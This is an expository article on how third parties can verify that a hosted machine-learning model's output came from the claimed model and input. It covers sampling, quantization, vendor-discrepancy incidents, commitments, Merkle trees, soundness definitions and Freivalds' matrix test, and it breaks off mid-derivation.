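# Verifiable computation for machine-learning inference: how a third party can check that an output came from a given model and input

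## Hosted models and why their outputs are hard to check

Verifiable computation is the branch of computer science that studies how to check work done on a computer the checker does not control, using much less computation than repeating the work. In machine learning, the work to check is inference, which means running a trained model on an input. A provider runs the model and returns an output. A verifier, who may be the paying customer or an outsider such as an auditor or regulator, wants evidence that the output came from the model and input the provider names, without having to trust the provider. In symbols, the provider claims that y = f(m, x), where y is the output, m the model, x the input and f the inference procedure.

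The problem of checking someone else's computation predates hosted models. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed how to rewrite the record of a long computation so that a small checker can test it by reading a few randomly chosen places. They pictured a single reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with untested hardware and software, and they pointed out that repeating a computation will not expose a systematic error in the implementation. The approach remained theoretical for a long time. Walfish and Blumberg write in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that early proofs of this kind would have taken thousands of years to generate and check. Interest revived from about 2007, as companies began to rent computing from cloud providers. In *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2010), Gennaro, Gentry and Parno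 gave the task its present name and its main constraint, that checking must take substantially less effort than computing from scratch. Working prototypes followed within a few years, some a trillion times faster than a naive implementation of the theory.

That line of work mostly assumes that the verifier knows the program, the input (or at least a short fingerprint of it) and the claimed output. A customer of a hosted language model knows the output, part of the input and almost nothing about the program.

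### From a prompt to a text

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and the customer reaches it through an application programming interface (API). When a prompt arrives, the provider's software puts a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer may never see) and the earlier turns of the conversation in front of it. The software marks where each turn begins with a fixed format called the chat template, then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

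The model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Running the tokens through these operations once is called a forward pass. It produces a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, with higher logits for entries that are more likely to come next.

Sampling turns the logits into a single token. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, token i has probability

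pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T).

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and at 0 the software picks the token with the largest logit ("greedy" sampling). Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

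The draw uses pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the sampling seed. Most current serving software uses the Gumbel-Max trick for the draw, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes. The software derives a noise value gᵢ from the seed for every token in the vocabulary, computes ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, and returns the token with the largest sum. The noise follows a distribution that makes the software return each token with exactly the probability pᵢ above. The logits, the temperature and the seed therefore fully determine which token the software returns.

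The software appends the chosen token to the document and repeats the whole procedure until the model produces a token that marks the end. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, and each draw depends on the tokens before it, so changing one early token can change the rest of the text. This complicates checking because even greedy sampling does not always give the same text on real services, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Small rounding differences in the logits can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

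The amount of rounding depends partly on the number format. bf16 stores a number in 16 bits and keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the fp8 formats use 8 bits. A 4-bit format can distinguish only 16 values, so the software stores a scale factor with each small block of weights and rounds every weight in the block to the nearest step. With a step of 0.05, for instance, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Converting a model to a coarser format is called quantization. In bf16, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes, but in 4-bit form they fill about 35, so the model needs fewer chips and moves less data for each token. The quantized model is slightly different from the original, and its answers may be nearly as good or noticeably worse.

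### What the customer does not see

Each term in y = f(m, x) includes things that stay on the provider's side. The model m consists of the weights and the format that holds them, but the customer gets only a name, such as a version number. The input x includes the system prompt, the chat template and whatever part of the conversation the software has kept, as well as the words the customer typed. The procedure f includes the temperature, the top-k and top-p limits, the seed, and the software and chips that do the arithmetic. The output y may also be incomplete, because reasoning models write long intermediate passages that many providers bill for but do not return. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, reports that these hidden tokens often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one.

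A provider could therefore make several changes unnoticed. It could answer from a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for, or from a coarsely quantized copy. It could edit the system prompt or overstate the number of hidden tokens. It could also return a stored answer to an earlier, similar question without running a model. (Prompt caching, which many providers offer, is more benign because the software reuses intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt but still computes the answer.) A reseller that passes requests on to someone else's model may not know what it is selling.

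Zhou and colleagues conclude that a customer who sees only individual outputs can detect neither a substituted model nor a false token count. Sampling makes variation normal, so getting a different text on a second try doesn't show that the model changed, and a small model will often write the same sentence as a large one. Comparing many outputs works better. An audit that did this in mid-2024 found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints differed from the reference weights.

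Changes to x and f can matter as much as changes to m. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding product to three changes that didn't affect the weights, so a check of the weights alone would have missed them. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. A new line in the system prompt, which capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100, lowered the score on one of the company's evaluations by 3%.

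### Two incidents from 2025

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so anyone with enough hardware can sell access to them. Users complained that tool calls went wrong with some vendors. A tool call is structured output that makes the surrounding software do something, such as run a search. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Moonshot compared the vendors with its own service in 2025, some reached only 61 to 72% similarity on tool calls.

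Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains how those percentages are calculated. The company sends the same 4,000 requests to each vendor and records which requests end in a tool call. The similarity score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made, and the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor also made. Because sampling is random, the official service does not score 100% against itself. In a later round, in November 2025, its own repeat runs averaged 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905, and Moonshot set the minimum for vendors at 73% and 80%, respectively. If the earlier round had a similar baseline, a score of 72% was less alarming than it sounds, though 61% was still well below the normal range.

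Four vendor results fell below the threshold in November. In the two lowest, one vendor made too many tool calls and the other made too few. Chutes scored 68.10% on K2 Thinking, with 3,657 tool calls where the official service made 1,958. These figures imply that it matched nearly all of the official calls and added about 1,750 of its own. Nebius scored 50.60% on K2 0905, with 644 calls to the official service's 1,274, which implies that it missed about three in five of the official calls.

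These scores show that the services differed, but not why. Corner-cutting may explain some of the differences, but there were also more ordinary causes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, advises users to use copies of Kimi K2 with a corrected chat template. Moonshot's November table also gives the share of K2 0905's tool calls that were in a valid format, which was 76% on vLLM and 73% on SGLang, another open-source program. Four commercial vendors scored 72 to 73%, so a vendor could have got much the same result by installing standard software in good faith. Using 4-bit arithmetic isn't always a way to cut costs either, since K2 Thinking is a 4-bit model in its original form,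 according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page.

The other incident involved a company serving its own models. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's own account, traces the problem to three separate bugs. The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share rose after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August and peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The second bug, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, began on 25 August. It gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters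 turned up in English answers. The third was a hidden fault in the compiler for those chips, triggered by a software update the same day. It sometimes made the servers' fast, approximate version of top-k selection drop the most probable token.

Anthropic was slow to find these bugs, although it had all the logs and weights. *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident record, still listed only two bugs on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later listed three. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from an isolated wrong token. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Claude also runs on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon,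 NVIDIA and Google, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) highlights how this added to the difficulty.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a customer in August 2025 could not have tested it, because they could not tell a bug from a deliberate cut in quality. Verification is also useful to honest providers. Routinely comparing live outputs with a trusted reference run might have shown within days that the most probable token was being dropped.

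### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Most methods for checking inference rely on three tools from cryptography. One is a cryptographic hash function H, which takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256). The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash or recover unknown data from its hash. SHA-256 thus gives a file of several hundred gigabytes a 32-byte fingerprint that anyone with the file can recompute.

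A commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later, or never. The simplest kind uses a hash function H. To commit to a value v, the provider picks a long random string r and publishes c = H(r, v). To open the commitment, it reveals r and v, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. The commitment is binding because the provider cannot find a different value that gives the same c. It is also hiding because r is random and secret. Without r, an observer who suspected that v was one of a few known values could hash each of them and see which one matched. In a model commitment, the provider publishes a short value that ties it to one exact set of weights, while keeping the weights private.

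Opening a plain hash commitment means revealing everything in it, which is awkward when the data run to hundreds of gigabytes and the verifier wants to look at one small block. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in layers. Suppose the provider divides its data into four blocks, b1 to b4:

```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
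        /         \            /         \
  h1 = H(b1)  h2 = H(b2)  h3 = H(b3)  h4 = H(b4)
```

The provider publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for b3, the provider sends b3 with two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3 from b3, then h34 from h3 and h4, then the root from h12 and h34, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, b3 is the block the provider committed to, since a false block would match only if there were a hash collision somewhere along the path. The verifier has not seen b1, b2 or b4. If the blocks must stay secret, the provider mixes a random string into each leaf, as in an ordinary commitment. Each doubling of the number of blocks adds one hash to the answer, so for a billion blocks the provider sends about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

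The blocks can be pieces of the weights, intermediate values from a run of the model, or log entries. The root commits the provider to this data, but it doesn't prove that the data are correct or that the provider used them. A company could publish the root of its large model and keep answering with the small one.

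## Four different demands: verifiability, reproducibility, auditability and certifiability

Suppose a lender sends each loan application to a language model that another company hosts. The model gives the application a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anything that scores at least 0.800. One applicant scores 0.799, so the lender turns her down.

The lender needs verifiability to check whether the hosting company used the model in the contract. The applicant needs reproducibility to find out whether her score was a fluke and the same application might pass next time. A year later, a regulator needs auditability to see what the model did with her application and with thousands of others. A court that hears her complaint needs certifiability so that it can rely on a statement about the decision without doing any technical work itself.

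| Demand | Who asks | What they hold | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | A party that does not trust the provider | The input, the claimed output, a model commitment and evidence from the provider | Whether y = f(m, x), with a small known chance of error and at much less than the cost of running the model |
| Reproducibility | Anyone able to run the model again | The full specification of the run | Whether a second run gives the same output, exactly or within a stated tolerance |
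| Auditability | An authorized party looking back | Records made at the time | What happened in any past run that the records cover |
| Certifiability | Someone who took no part in the check | A signed statement of the result | That a named checker found the claim true, within a stated scope and period |

### One rejected application

The lender has the application (x), the score (y) and the model commitment that the hosting company published. To check the score, it also needs evidence from the company, such as a cryptographic proof. A good checking method accepts honest claims and has only a small chance of accepting a false one. The next section defines these conditions precisely. Checking must also require few computing resources, because a lender with the weights and hardware to repeat every run would have little reason to pay another company to run the model.

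Some methods meet these conditions only in part. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cryptographic proofs for machine learning, gives the example of a scheme that tests whether a result looks right but not how the provider got it, so a provider could save money by resubmitting an old result with its old proof.

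Even a perfect check of the applicant's score would not verify the next applicant's. Zhou and colleagues define a broader goal, service integrity, which covers everything the customer sends. For each input, the service must return each possible text with nearly the same probability as the contracted model would, and its bill must match the tokens it used. A lender that wants service integrity has to check many answers, or all of them.

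The answer to the applicant's question depends on what counts as the same run. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, score 69,370 California mortgage applications from 2018, then applied a fixed cutoff to the scores. They kept the weights, applications and cutoff the same, changed the numerical settings, and compared the decisions with those from a reference run in 64-bit arithmetic. Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no decisions. TF32, a faster mode on NVIDIA chips that rounds the inputs to each multiplication to about three significant digits, changed 23 decisions on one type of chip and 21 on another. Serving the model through vLLM changed 178 decisions in a 16-bit format and 1,789, or 2.6%, in an 8-bit one.

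The mechanism is simple. If s is the reference score, t the cutoff and δ the numerical error, a decision can change only when |s − t| ≤ |δ|. The applicant is 0.001 below the cutoff, so an error of +0.001 would get her the loan. Which people benefit can depend on the chip. Over four tasks, including the mortgage one, TF32 changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on the other, and the overlap that Zhang and Chu report implies that only about 22 were the same. (The model was not good at ranking mortgage applications, so these numbers show how sensitive such decisions can be, not how often real lenders' decisions change.)

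Each of these configurations repeated its own decisions when Zhang and Chu ran it a second time. The 8-bit service might therefore reject the applicant every time she asked, while the reference run would approve her every time. Both are reproducible, but they have different specifications. So Zhang and Chu distinguish whether a configuration repeats its own results, whether results hold across configurations, and whether an outsider can confirm which configuration ran. They add that nobody can currently confirm a hosted service's settings. Two matching runs don't prove that a configuration will keep repeating its results, since a third run of a larger model changed four decisions.

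The applicant can't run this test herself unless the weights and settings are public. If the hosting company reruns her application and gets 0.799 again, she learns that the score was probably not a fluke. She doesn't learn which model produced it, because a cheap substitute would also give the same score each time.

The company may have replaced the model by the time the regulator arrives. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) points out that a hosted model can also change while keeping the same name. Rerunning an old application is therefore a poor way to find out what happened to it, and *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) concludes that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time. Besides the score, the regulator needs the details that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists: who changed which configuration, on which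 model version and with whose approval. The regulator can draw conclusions only about runs covered by unaltered records.

The court didn't choose what to test, and its judges won't run any software, so it needs a document in which someone it has reason to trust states what they checked, how, and for what period the result holds. For example, an accredited auditor might certify that the applicant's score came from the model that the lender's risk committee approved in March. A proof that anyone can check would help, because the court could appoint its own expert to check it. The expert would still need evidence that the commitment in the proof belongs to the March model.

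### Competing definitions

These definitions are not standard, and "auditability" has the widest range of meanings. Xing and colleagues use it for a verifier's ability to confirm that the prover used the data it committed to earlier. Under the definitions above, this is part of verifiability, since a proof about the wrong weights is not evidence about the model in the contract. Xing and colleagues agree that every scheme should have this property because, they argue, a check without it would show only that the prover had done some work. They list it separately because a few published schemes check the computation but do not constrain the data that go into it.

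The company Gensyn uses "auditable" to mean something close to reproducible. Its paper *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "fully auditable" because outsiders can repeat every operation of its training on various kinds of ordinary hardware and get identical bits. This concerns training, so it doesn't help a customer check whether a hosted service is running that model today.

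Writers on governance usually use "auditability" in a broader sense. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's decisions understandable to people. They also include "reviewability", a related idea that centers on documentation and system logs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) treats auditability as a consequence of accountability, meaning that a third party can assess the system and assign responsibility for a failure.

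*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a definition closer to the one in the table. It says that authorized parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an AI agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards.

"Certify" is also used loosely. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, makes certification by schools part of auditability. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that a proof lets one party certify that a result came from the claimed computation, which this section calls verification. A vendor that advertises a "fully auditable" model might therefore be offering a training run that others can repeat, or only a log, so a buyer has to ask which.

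### Where the demands come apart

An answer can be verifiable even if nobody can reproduce it. Suppose the hosting company picks a secret random string and publishes a commitment to it. The customer then sends its own random string, and the company's software hashes the two together to get the sampling seed. The customer's string prevents the company from trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes. The company returns the answer with a proof that it follows from the committed weights, the prompt and the two strings, then deletes its secret string. Anyone can still check the proof, but no one can rerun the model with the same seed.

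The reverse happens with open models. If a developer publishes the weights, the seed and software that always gives the same result on a given chip, anyone with that chip can repeat a run exactly. This shows whether the output is right, but the person checking has to do as much computation as the provider did. Getting the same result on different chips may cost even more. In Zhang and Chu's tests on an H100, a data-center chip from NVIDIA, strict 32-bit arithmetic cost about $42 per million decisions, compared with under $6 for an ordinary 16-bit setup, though some of the difference came from other changes in the software. A large company could afford to repeat a few runs, but the applicant probably couldn't, and neither could a customer who wanted to check every answer.

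A check also leaves nothing to audit if nobody keeps the record. *Caleta* (2026) describes a program for running language models on one's own computer. The program starts only if the hash of the model file matches the expected value, but by default it doesn't keep the prompts. The user has good evidence of having loaded the right file, but a later auditor could not find out what the user asked. Similarly, suppose the lender checked a proof of the applicant's score and then deleted the application, the score and the proof under its privacy policy. The check would have been sound, but the regulator would have only the lender's word that it took place.

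Good records may not show which weights the provider used. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that sends safety-engineering questions to hosted models and keeps a detailed log. For each run, the tool records its own software version, the model's name, the temperature, the seed and hashes of the main input files. For each call to the model, it adds the time, the token counts and hashes of the prompt and the response. An auditor can use the log to establish exactly what the tool sent and received. But the log would still be accurate if the provider had quietly switched to a quantized copy under the same name. The developers acknowledge that they can't guarantee identical decoding by the provider, and say they therefore rely on the log.

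Finally, a check may convince only the person who took part in it. Suppose the hosting company divides the trace of a run into four blocks and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over them. The lender picks a block at random, the company opens it, and the lender recomputes that part of the run. If one block is false, the lender has a one in four chance of catching it, and over many runs it will very probably catch a company that cheats regularly. The lender is convinced because it knows it chose the blocks at random after the company published the root. A court that reads the transcript afterwards doesn't know this, since the two companies could have agreed beforehand to avoid the false blocks.

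The usual remedy is a non-interactive proof, which the prover can make without any message from the verifier. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) recommends this form where there may be many verifiers. Alternatively, someone the court trusts can choose the blocks and sign the result. The court then relies on that person's honesty, as it does with other expert evidence.

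### How the demands affect each other

Reproducibility makes verification much simpler. If two honest runs always give identical bits, a verifier can repeat a few runs and compare hashes, and any difference means something in the specification has changed. If honest runs differ slightly, the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a dishonest provider can cheat undetected within that margin. Zhang and Chu point out that a tolerance also leaves decisions near a cutoff unsettled. With a tolerance of 0.002, the applicant's 0.799 would be consistent with both approval and rejection. Verification is still possible without reproducibility, since a proof about one run can be checked without repeating it.

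Reproducibility also helps auditors, who can rerun a sample of logged requests to look for false entries. But it can't replace the log, since nobody can repeat a run without knowing what went into it.

Secrecy is a more serious source of conflict, because a provider wants to protect its weights and system prompts while an auditor wants to look at them. A similar conflict arose in Austria after a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Antunes (2025), a court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The firm gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrecy. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in February 2025. As Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains,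 a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

This solution lets one authorized party see what the public can't, and commitments can make it more useful. Balan and colleagues describe how a provider could open its model commitment for a regulator while giving ordinary users proofs that refer to the same commitment. The regulator could examine the model in private, and the lender could then check that the applicant's score came from that model, without the lender or the applicant seeing the weights.

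Customers' privacy creates a similar problem for logs. The hazard-analysis tool stores only hashes of prompts and responses unless the user asks for the full text. If the applicant gave a regulator a copy of her application, the regulator could confirm that it matched a stored hash. But the regulator could not use the hashes to check whether the lender had treated similar applicants unfairly, because that requires reading their applications. Storing the full text would make such an audit possible, but a data breach would then expose more of the customers' information.

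A certificate depends on the check and the records behind it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a system that issues signed receipts for an AI system's policy decisions after storing the evidence. The signature makes later changes to a receipt detectable, but it doesn't show that the software that made the decision was working properly. The paper concludes that showing this would require trusted hardware or a proof system. An auditor's signature has the same limitation. If the auditor looked only at the lender's log, which gives just the model's name, the auditor has no basis for certifying which weights the company used.

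The scope of a certificate also matters, because a model can pass an audit in one configuration and fail it in another. Zhang and Chu had a larger model, Mistral Small 3.2, classify 20,000 people in census data as employed or not, then tested whether the rates at which it selected men and women were within 5 percentage points of each other. With strict 32-bit arithmetic the gap was 5.67 points and the model failed, but in an 8-bit service the gap was 4.17 points and it passed. The 8-bit service was probably not fairer. It selected more people overall (54% rather than 45%), and when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the 32-bit version, the gap was 5.41 points and it failed again. None of their configurations changed a result under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, so this may rarely affect an actual legal test. Still, a company could look for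 settings under which its model passes. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, not the company, decide in advance which configurations to test. They would also reopen the audit when the chip or its driver changes, unless rerunning the model on the same data gives the same decisions and results.

Regulators have so far shown more interest in records than in verification. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. Zhou and colleagues reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations, including the AI Act, and found none that requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request. In April 2026, US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It explicitly sets no enforceable standards and, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive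 Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, doesn't apply to generative AI. A lender that wants verifiable scores would therefore have to negotiate for them. It can't add the strongest protections alone, because the ten cryptographic and hardware methods in Zhou and colleagues' survey that protect against a dishonest provider all need the provider's cooperation.

### Correctness, fairness and explanation

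The applicant's score could satisfy all four demands and still be wrong. Her application might contain an error, or the model might have learned to penalize people from her neighborhood. In either case, a proof would show only that the company ran its model correctly on the input it had. A proof can likewise confirm that a model produced a piece of advice even if the advice is dangerous. Auditors have to test separately whether a model is accurate, fair or safe. Verification can then help show that the model they tested is the one in use.

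Meeting all four demands would still not give the applicant reasons for the decision. In CK's case, the CJEU held that a person has a right to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge an automated decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A proof that y = f(m, x) does not explain the decision, but it could support an explanation by ruling out that the company was explaining one model and using another.

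Zhang and Chu's results show that a model's predictions can be reproducible without being accurate. They also had the Qwen model predict which hospital patients with diabetes would return within 30 days. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, it made the same 19,938 decisions on three different chips. But given one patient who came back and one who didn't, it ranked the returning patient as higher risk only about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance.

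## What a checking scheme must guarantee

To check the applicant's score of 0.799, the lender makes some random choices, perhaps asks the hosting company questions, and then accepts or rejects the company's statement that y = f(m, x). The value of this procedure depends on how often it gives the wrong answer, what resources it requires, and who can use the result.

### Completeness and soundness

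Completeness protects honest providers. If the statement is true and the provider follows the procedure, then

Pr[verifier accepts] ≥ 1 − δc,

where δc is the completeness error. Soundness protects the verifier. If the statement is false, then whatever the provider does,

Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ δs,

where δs is the soundness error. A scheme needs both properties, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete.

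The words "whatever the provider does" cover frauds that nobody has thought of yet, so the designer of a sound scheme only has to describe correct behavior. Walfish and Blumberg contrast this with spam detection, where the designer has to work out what bad messages look like.

The soundness error, δs, is the chance that a false claim passes, which is different from the chance that a claim that passed is false. If δs is 1% and the provider lies about every answer, the verifier accepts about 1% of the answers, all of them false.

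Textbook definitions often allow both errors to be as high as 1/3, because repeating the check can shrink them. If δc is zero, the verifier can run the check k times with fresh random choices and accept only if every run passes, which lowers the soundness error to δs^k. If δs is 1/3, 20 runs lower the error to about 3 in 10 billion, and 81 runs lower it below 2^−128 (about 3 × 10^−39), a common target in cryptography. But if δc is 1%, an honest provider would fail at least one of 20 runs 18% of the time, so the verifier would have to tolerate some failures and do more runs to keep the soundness error as low.

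When the weights are secret, ordinary soundness isn't quite enough. Suppose the statement to be proved is that some set of weights matches the commitment and gives the score y. There are far more possible sets of weights than 256-bit hashes, so a huge number of sets share each hash, and for any score the company wants, one of those sets may well give it. The statement could then be true even though nobody could ever find those weights.

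Knowledge soundness closes this gap by requiring that the prover actually has the weights. Formally, an efficient algorithm called an extractor must be able to recover the weights from any prover that convinces the verifier more than a negligible fraction of the time. The extractor rewinds the prover to an earlier point and sends it different challenges. It exists only in the security argument, since a real verifier can't rewind the provider's computers. The provider can't feasibly find two sets of weights with the same commitment, so the weights it has must be the ones it committed to.

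### Why checking must be cheap

A verifier with the weights, the input and all the settings of a deterministic run can rerun the model and compare the outputs. Both errors are then zero, so rerunning meets every condition so far. The provider could also send the complete trace, but Walfish and Blumberg point out that checking all of it takes as much work as the original computation. Verifiable computation is a separate subject only because the verifier has to check efficiently.

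The classic definition of an interactive proof allows the verifier to rerun the model. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced these proofs in 1985. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier may take any time polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n¹⁰ steps. This makes sense for problems that the verifier could never solve alone. But a forward pass also takes polynomial time, so a verifier that ignores the prover's messages and runs the model satisfies the definition.

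Gennaro, Gentry and Parno's 2010 definition of verifiable computation adds the missing requirement. A client wants a worker to compute a function F on many inputs, and they use four algorithms:

- KeyGen(F, λ) → (PK, SK). The client runs this once for each function. It gives the public key PK to the worker and keeps the secret key SK. The security parameter λ sets how hard it is to cheat.
- ProbGen(SK, x) → (σx, τx). For each input x, the client makes an encoded version σx for the worker and a secret value τx for itself.
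- Compute(PK, σx) → σy. The worker computes an encoded answer.
- Verify(SK, τx, σy) → y or ⊥. The client recovers the answer y, or rejects (⊥).

An honest worker's answer must always pass. A worker with realistic computing power must have only a negligible chance of passing with a false answer, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows. ProbGen and Verify together must take less work than computing F.

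Unlike the definition of interactive proofs, this definition measures the verifier's work relative to the computation itself, requires the honest worker to run in polynomial time, and allows only one message in each direction. The tradeoff is that it does not protect against provers with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call such a scheme an argument rather than a proof, though in practice most people use "proof" for both.

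The definition leaves KeyGen out of the comparison because the client can spread that work over many inputs. If the setup takes S units of computation, one run of the model takes T and one check takes v, the client saves work after n inputs when S + nv < nT, or n > S/(T − v). If the setup takes as much computation as 1,000 runs and a check takes a tenth as much as a run, the client has saved work overall after 1,112 inputs.

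A hosted model doesn't fit this definition directly, because the client has to know F to run KeyGen and the provider wants to keep the weights secret. In *Pinocchio*, which describes an early working system, Parno, Howell and colleagues extend the definition to functions F(u, w), where the client supplies u and the worker supplies w. For a language model, F can be the architecture, u the prompt and the model commitment, and w the weights. F also has to check that w matches the commitment. The setup then covers every model with the same architecture, so a provider that retrains its model needs a new commitment but not a new setup.

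Walfish and Blumberg ask that a protocol either take less work than running the computation or handle one that the verifier couldn't run at all, for instance because it uses the prover's private data. The second advantage matters when the weights are secret, as in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a developer proves how well a committed model performs on text that an auditor chooses. Liang, Guo and colleagues report that proving the main operations of a forward pass over 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

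The 13-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations to process 512 tokens, so a chip that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 0.13 seconds. An auditor with such a chip and the weights might save no time by checking a proof, which takes half a second. The auditor in this system can't rerun the model, though, without the weights.

The prover does much more work than the verifier. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno require only that the prover's time be polynomial, which would allow a proof that takes a thousand times as long to produce as the answer. Walfish and Blumberg accept some overhead in exchange for assurance. In 2015 the best systems they surveyed needed 10 to 100 times the work of the plain computation, and they achieved this only for certain kinds of computation. How much overhead is tolerable depends on the use. A provider might accept a factor of 100 for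 one disputed loan decision, but not for every message in a chat service.

Succinctness is a stricter requirement than fast checking. It requires both the proof's length and the time to check it to grow much more slowly than the computation. In *Pinocchio*, proofs are 288 bytes regardless of the computation's size, and the verifier's work grows only with the length of the inputs and outputs.

### Freivalds' test

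Matrix products make up most of the work in a forward pass. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple way to check a matrix product with much less computation than multiplying the matrices takes. The lecture notes *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* describe it as one of the first published uses of randomization in algorithms. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, uses it to introduce the power of randomness before defining interactive proofs.

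Suppose a provider claims that C = AB for n × n matrices. The verifier draws a random vector r of n numbers, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. This takes three matrix-vector products, each with about n² multiplications (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). Computing AB the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4096, the test takes about 5.0 × 10⁷ multiplications and recomputing the product takes about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, or about 1,365 times as many.

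Here is a small example:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |        | 43  51 |
```

The provider's C has one wrong entry, 51 instead of 50. If the verifier draws r = (1, 3), then Br = (23, 31) and A(Br) = (85, 193), but Cr = (85, 196). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects. The difference, 3, is the error of 1 times the second entry of r. The verifier would have missed the error only if that entry had been 0.

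The general error bound is easiest to derive over a finite field. Take a prime p, use only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and replace every result with its remainder after division by p. Addition, subtraction and multiplication are exact, and it is possible to divide by any number except 0. If C = AB, then A(Br) = Cr for every r, so the test always accepts. If C is wrong, let D = AB − C. At least one entry of D, say dᵢⱼ, is not zero. The test can accept only if row i of Dr is zero:

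dᵢⱼrⱼ + s = 0,

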